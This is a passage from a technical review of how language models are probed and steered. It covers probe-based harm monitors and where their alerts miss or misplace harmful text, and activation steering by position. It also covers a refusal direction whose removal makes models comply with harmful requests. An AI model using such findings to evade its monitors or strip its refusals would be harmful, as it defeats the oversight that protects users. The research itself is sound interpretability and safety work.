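A heat map colours each token by the probe's score at its position. With a linear probe and mean pooling, the monitor's overall score is exactly the average of these scores, so the map correctly shows how much each position contributed to the decision. With max pooling, only the highest score affects the decision. With attention pooling, the map has to show each position's value multiplied by its attention weight. Otherwise, a token that had almost no influence may appear bright.

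The causal mask prevents the hidden state at position 40 from depending on later tokens, so if the score first crosses the threshold there, the first 40 tokens were enough to trigger it. The map therefore shows when a monitor could have intervened. It does not show that the fortieth token caused the alert, since the decisive word may be at position 12 and its effect may have become readable only at position 40. Replacing individual words and rerunning the prompt would help to find the cause.

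A probe can support claims about which passage is harmful only if it learned to locate harm. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes that were identical except that one had a label for every short passage and the other had a single label for the whole conversation. The scores below, from one learning rate, measure detection at low false-positive rates, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

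| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per passage | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The probe with conversation labels was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained harm, but far worse at locating the harm within it. The pattern was the same at the other two learning rates. A high detection rate for whole texts therefore doesn't mean that the bright spots on a map reliably mark where the harm is.

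Even with passage labels, a probe's alerts do not line up exactly with the harmful text. At the looser of its two thresholds, Beam's probe flagged 21.0% of the passages labelled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. Many of the flagged passages appeared harmful on inspection, so some of these errors came from the labels. The rest may reflect earlier harmful text, traces of which can persist in the language model's hidden states and the probe's recurrent memory. Among 2,828 harmful conversations, the first alert fell within the first harmful passage in 1,586, before it in 279 and after it in 795. The probe missed the other 168.

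Low probe scores are as easy to misread as high ones. The final tokens in Doda's missed prompts had low scores, but their hidden states still differed from harmless ones in directions the probe could not detect.

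## Steering experiments: where a vector is taken from and where it is added

Steering changes hidden states, whereas a probe only reads them. Researchers choose positions in example texts and compute a vector from the hidden states there. They then choose positions in a new text, which usually contains different words, and add the vector there. If the vector still has the intended effect, that effect can't depend much on the tokens at those positions.

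### Early choices

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner and colleagues ran a model on two short contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted one prompt's hidden states from the other's at each position and added the differences at the first positions of a new prompt. Rimsky and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024). They computed the vector at the letter of the chosen answer and added it at every position after the user's prompt.

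*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) describes the search for a refusal vector mentioned earlier. Arditi and colleagues computed candidate vectors by subtracting the average hidden state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, at the chat-template tokens that follow the instruction. Adding the best candidate made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing its direction from every position and layer made them comply with harmful ones. The template tokens are the same in every prompt, so the subtraction cancels their identity. The position still matters, though, because Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented at the user's last word and refusal at the last template token.

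### How an edit at one position reaches later ones

Suppose someone adds a vector $r$ with strength $\alpha$ at position 4 of the Space Needle sentence, after layer 15. Leaving out normalisation and position encodings, the key and value at that position in layer 16 become

$$k_4' = k_4 + \alpha W_K r, \qquad v_4' = v_4 + \alpha W_V r.$$

The first change makes position 9 attend to position 4 more or less than before. The second adds something to what position 9 copies from position 4, in proportion to the attention weight. Position 9 then carries part of the edit into higher layers. Positions 1 to 3 never change, because of the causal mask.

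*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes how a model caches the prompt's keys and values instead of recomputing them for each new token, and how every generated token attends to them. One edit to the prompt's activations can therefore influence the whole reply.

An edit at the last prompt token can also act through the text, because that position produces the first word of the reply, which all later words depend on. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found evidence of this with a vector trained to improve reasoning and applied at the last layer. The researchers identified the token whose probability the vector raised most at the start of the reply. Adding just that token to each prompt reproduced a substantial part of the vector's gain in accuracy.

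Adding $r$ at every position has a simpler effect. Attention weights sum to one, so a head's average becomes

$$\sum_i a_i\,(v_i + \alpha W_V r) = \sum_i a_i v_i + \alpha W_V r.$$

Adding the same vector at every position adds the same term to a head's output, wherever the head attends. It also shifts all the keys by the same amount. Softmax cancels that shift, but the change to the query can still redirect attention. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that steering a whole sequence may act like a constant bias added to the layers.

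### Which hidden states make a good vector

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only the source of the steering vector. They steered Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards 20 targets: 11 topics (such as cats or coffee), 7 styles (such as emoji-heavy writing), refusal, and readable nonsense. They added the vector only while the model was answering unrelated questions. An answer counted as a success if another model judged that it showed the target and was readable.

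For the emoji target, the source text could be a question preceded by an instruction to use emojis, an answer full of emojis, or both. The table gives the average success rate over the three models.

| Source text | State of the last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

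Vectors taken from answers alone worked worst, although answers show the target behaviour most clearly. Ye and colleagues conclude that good vectors come more from states where the model is about to produce the behaviour than from states that follow it. This would also explain the middle row, because at the end of a finished answer the model is about to stop, whereas the mean includes many positions where it was about to write another emoji.

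A later experiment used source texts that stop just before the target, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", preceded by an instruction and examples about dogs. The state at the last token of these texts gave the best vectors in all three models, even though its token label, "my", has nothing to do with dogs.

Another test used 16 tasks, such as naming antonyms. Vectors taken just before the answer steered the model far better than a vector averaged over a text that included the answer. But that text had no instruction or worked examples, and its vector was an average instead of a last-token state, so the presence of the answer was only one of several differences.

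The most informative result for the persistence assumption comes from a method called tail subtraction. The state at "my" also reflects the final question and the wording of the unfinished answer. Ye and colleagues ran that last part alone, without the instruction or examples, and subtracted its state:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{full}} - h_{\text{tail}}.$$

Vectors averaged from these tail-subtraction differences succeeded 86.3% of the time in Gemma, 54.6% in Llama and 72.5% in Qwen, compared with 28.8%, 16.8% and 40.6% for averages of the unsubtracted states. Subtracting ordinary negative examples helped less, giving 60.1%, 34.8% and 58.4%. Both runs in tail subtraction end in "my", so the subtraction should remove most of what the state encodes about that token, and the vectors worked better with it removed.

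Each of these figures is the best result from a grid of layers and strengths, so a single setting chosen in advance would probably do worse. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, vectors taken from prompts alone or from unfinished answers still beat vectors averaged over answers. They note that Chen and colleagues, who studied a few personality traits, reached a different conclusion about source texts.

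### When steering one token equals adding another

A prompt adds tokens for later positions to attend to, while steering alters tokens that are already there. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when the two have the same effect on an attention head. Let $w_i = e^{s_i}$ be the weight of position $i$ before softmax divides by the total. If $n$ is the last token of the prompt and someone appends a further token $p$, the head's average is

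$$o_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i v_i + w_p v_p}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i + w_p}.$$

Steering position $n$ gives the same result without the extra token if it changes the weight and value there to

$$w_n' = w_n + w_p, \qquad v_n' = \frac{w_n v_n + w_p v_p}{w_n + w_p}.$$

For example, if $w_n = 1$ and $w_p = 3$, position $n$ needs a weight of 4 and a value that is one quarter its own and three quarters that of the missing token. A single vector can make both changes if some direction alters the attention a position receives without altering its value. Position $n$ then contributes what the two tokens would have contributed together, even though the missing token never appeared in the text.

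The required vector depends on the query of the attending position. Zhu and Zhu prove that a vector that works for one query also works for any query that differs from it only in directions orthogonal to a subspace of one or two dimensions. In a head with 128-dimensional keys, the query can therefore vary in at least 126 dimensions. For queries outside this set, the error is at most proportional to their distance from it. Longer prompts and more steered positions can add constraints, and measured errors on OLMo 3 7B were larger in both cases. The proof covers one layer with the other hidden states held fixed, so it doesn't establish that a steered model and a prompted model behave alike.

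### Steering only the start of a reply

The same paper tests Prefix Steering, which applies an ordinary steering vector only at the last prompt token, or there and at the next few tokens. The tests covered OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were safety, sentiment, politeness, and either putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box or leaving the box out. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less damage to accuracy on exam or maths questions, but steering throughout gave stronger control in some settings. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, but steering was better on safety and on leaving the box out.

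In one example, a user asked for instructions to synthesise an opioid. After an edit to the last prompt token alone, the model began its reply with "Sorry" and refused. The cached keys and values may have sustained the refusal, but the word "Sorry" may have done so too, since a reply that starts with an apology usually continues as one. An opening word less obviously explains the format of a final answer that follows a long stretch of reasoning, though the reasoning text could have passed the effect on to the answer.

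Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish between these routes. One could distinguish them by restoring the original keys and values after the first few words, or by keeping the edit and forcing the model to continue from the words it would have written without steering.

### How much steering each location tolerates

With fewer steered positions, each one generally needs a stronger push. Suppose steering a set of positions $S$ with strength $\lambda$ barely changes the attention weights. To add the same amount to a head's output through position $j$ alone, the strength must be

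$$\beta = \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

If 20 steered positions each receive 5% of the attention, $\beta$ is 20 times $\lambda$. Zhu and Zhu compared several strengths at a single token, and the one this formula predicted came closest to reproducing the attention output of full steering. They don't recommend this strength as the best setting for behaviour, because matching full steering may also reproduce its side effects.

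In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. They needed a maximum steering strength for each set-up, which they measured at four locations. They chose the lowest strength at which most replies began to turn into nonsense.

| Where they added the vector | Gemma-2B | Llama-2-7B |
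|---|---|---|
| Every token of the prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Last token of the prompt | 50 | 80 |
| Every token of the reply | 50 | 80 |
| Every token of both | 3 | 3 |

The model tolerated steering 10 to 16 times stronger at the last prompt token than across the whole prompt, roughly as the formula suggests for short prompts. But steering every token of a reply, up to 32 of them, had the same limit as steering a single prompt token, so the number of steered positions can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps the model needs an intact version of the question. Steering the whole prompt alters every position that holds the question, while steering only the last token or the reply leaves most of those positions unchanged.

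Results from Bao and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained separate vectors for each location to bring a given concept into a reply. A judge scored how well the concept appeared, and an overall score also accounted for fluency and whether the reply followed the instruction. Both scores run from 0 to 2.

| Steered positions | Gemma-2-9B: concept | Gemma-2-9B: overall | Qwen2.5-32B: concept | Qwen2.5-32B: overall |
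|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two | 1.14 | 0.92 | 1.33 | 1.16 |

Steering the whole prompt inserted the concept most strongly but gave the lowest overall scores. Bao and colleagues suggest that it draws attention away from the instruction. They say steering the first tokens had a weak effect because those tokens hold only formatting and, apart from the BOS token, receive little attention.

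On a small set of school maths problems, steering four prompt tokens lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score far less than full steering did. The model scored 97.0% without steering, 78.2% with four-token steering and 6.6% with full steering. But the prompts in the location comparison averaged only 13 to 21 tokens. On maths prompts of about 1,000 tokens, both Gemma models scored lower with four-token steering than with full steering, while Qwen still scored higher.

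Bao and colleagues say that a vector made for full steering can't simply be moved to a few prompt tokens, because the best directions differ. Zhu and Zhu did this with ordinary vectors and got good results. However, Zhu and Zhu searched for a new strength each time, which Bao and colleagues wanted to avoid, and most of their tasks asked for a general manner, such as politeness, rather than a specific concept. Testing both kinds of vector on the same tasks would show how much the direction has to change.

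### Random and adaptive choice of positions

If a vector's effect depended on the token it was added to, steering at random positions should often fail. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability $p$, using a direction built from SAE features. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens achieved more than 95% of the reduction in toxic language that came from steering all of them at the same strength per token. For fear and sadness, up to 70% of the tokens had to be steered to reach three quarters of the full effect. The best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell.

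They also compared steering random tokens with steering a block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start. At $p = 0.5$, steering random tokens raised the probability of fearful text about twice as much as steering the 32-token block. This is weak evidence about the value of early positions, because the block method makes one random choice per text and leaves half of all texts unsteered. Its average effect would double if it steered every text.

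A later paper by the same group asks whether a better choice than chance exists. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues project each hidden state onto the desired direction $u$ and steer only where the projection is lowest:

$$\text{steer position } t \text{ if } h_t \cdot u \le \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets the share of tokens to steer. A second method also keeps a running average of recent projections, so it steers more when a whole passage drifts away from the target than when a single token does.

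With the smallest budgets, these methods had two to three times the effect of random selection. By steering about half the tokens, the second method reached 89–92% of the full effect on fear and sadness. It also kept the text more fluent. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity on instruction-following replies was 23.0 without steering, 41.2 with full steering, 30.2 when a random half of the tokens was steered, and 23.9 when the second method chose the half.

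Position therefore matters when the budget is small, but these rules select positions by their current hidden state, not by the word there. Prompts also seem to affect positions unevenly. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares hidden states with and without a steering prompt and finds large changes at some positions and almost none at others. It proposes a separate steering strength for each token to imitate this pattern.

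### What success shows about the tokens

If a vector reduces toxicity when added at a random half of a text's tokens, including nouns, commas and fragments of names, its effect can't depend on what each token means. It works as long as later layers respond to the added direction, whether or not each position still represents its input token. Successful steering of this kind is therefore not evidence for or against the persistence assumption.

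Edits aimed at one word, by contrast, depend on where they are made. To make the Space Needle sentence about another tower, a researcher would have to change the position where the model has assembled the name, as factual-editing methods do. Adding the difference between two towers at "is" or "the" should work less well. If it did work less well, that would be evidence that position 4 represents the tower, but it would not support labeling that position "le".

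Ye and colleagues tested topic vectors, which change the subject of a model's answers without changing which word a particular position represents. For example, their vector for cats adds mentions of cats to answers to unrelated questions. A direct test would subtract the hidden state at "dog" from the hidden state at "cat" and add the result to a deep hidden state at "dog". If the model's later output put a cat in the dog's role, and the same edit at neighbouring positions had no such effect, the position would still have been supplying its word's identity to later layers.

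### Steering at BOS and sink positions

Many heads attend to the BOS position, so it seems a natural place to steer, but few experiments have tested this directly. The usual method of making a steering vector, subtracting the states of two contrasting prompts, fails there. The BOS state can't depend on the text after it, so it is the same for both prompts and the difference is zero. Researchers have to take the vector from another position or train it.

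The near-constant sink state also dilutes any vector added to it. With the vector lengths from the earlier numerical example, normalisation would make an edit at the sink about 22 times weaker than the same edit elsewhere, although the extra attention the sink receives could partly offset this. An edit strong enough to have an effect might also move the BOS key out of the compact cluster that *SinkRouter* (2026) reports for such keys, and so disrupt the sink.

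The closest experiment changes the attention mask. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets the BOS position attend to the whole prompt at a single layer, so that its state takes in information about the text. In four models, average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with step-by-step prompting alone. The attention sink at BOS also received less attention, and the words and image parts of the prompt received more. The gain could therefore come from the information stored at BOS or from the weaker sink.

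Zhu and colleagues also tested SinkTrack, which is closer to steering because it injects features of the context into the sink's hidden state. It beat step-by-step prompting in one of the four models and did worse in the other three, although they used its published settings and did not tune it for each task. Neither method tries to change a behaviour such as refusal. A study that did could train one vector for the BOS position and another for an ordinary formatting token, tuning the strength of each separately. If the BOS vector worked, its effect could not come from changing the meaning of a word.
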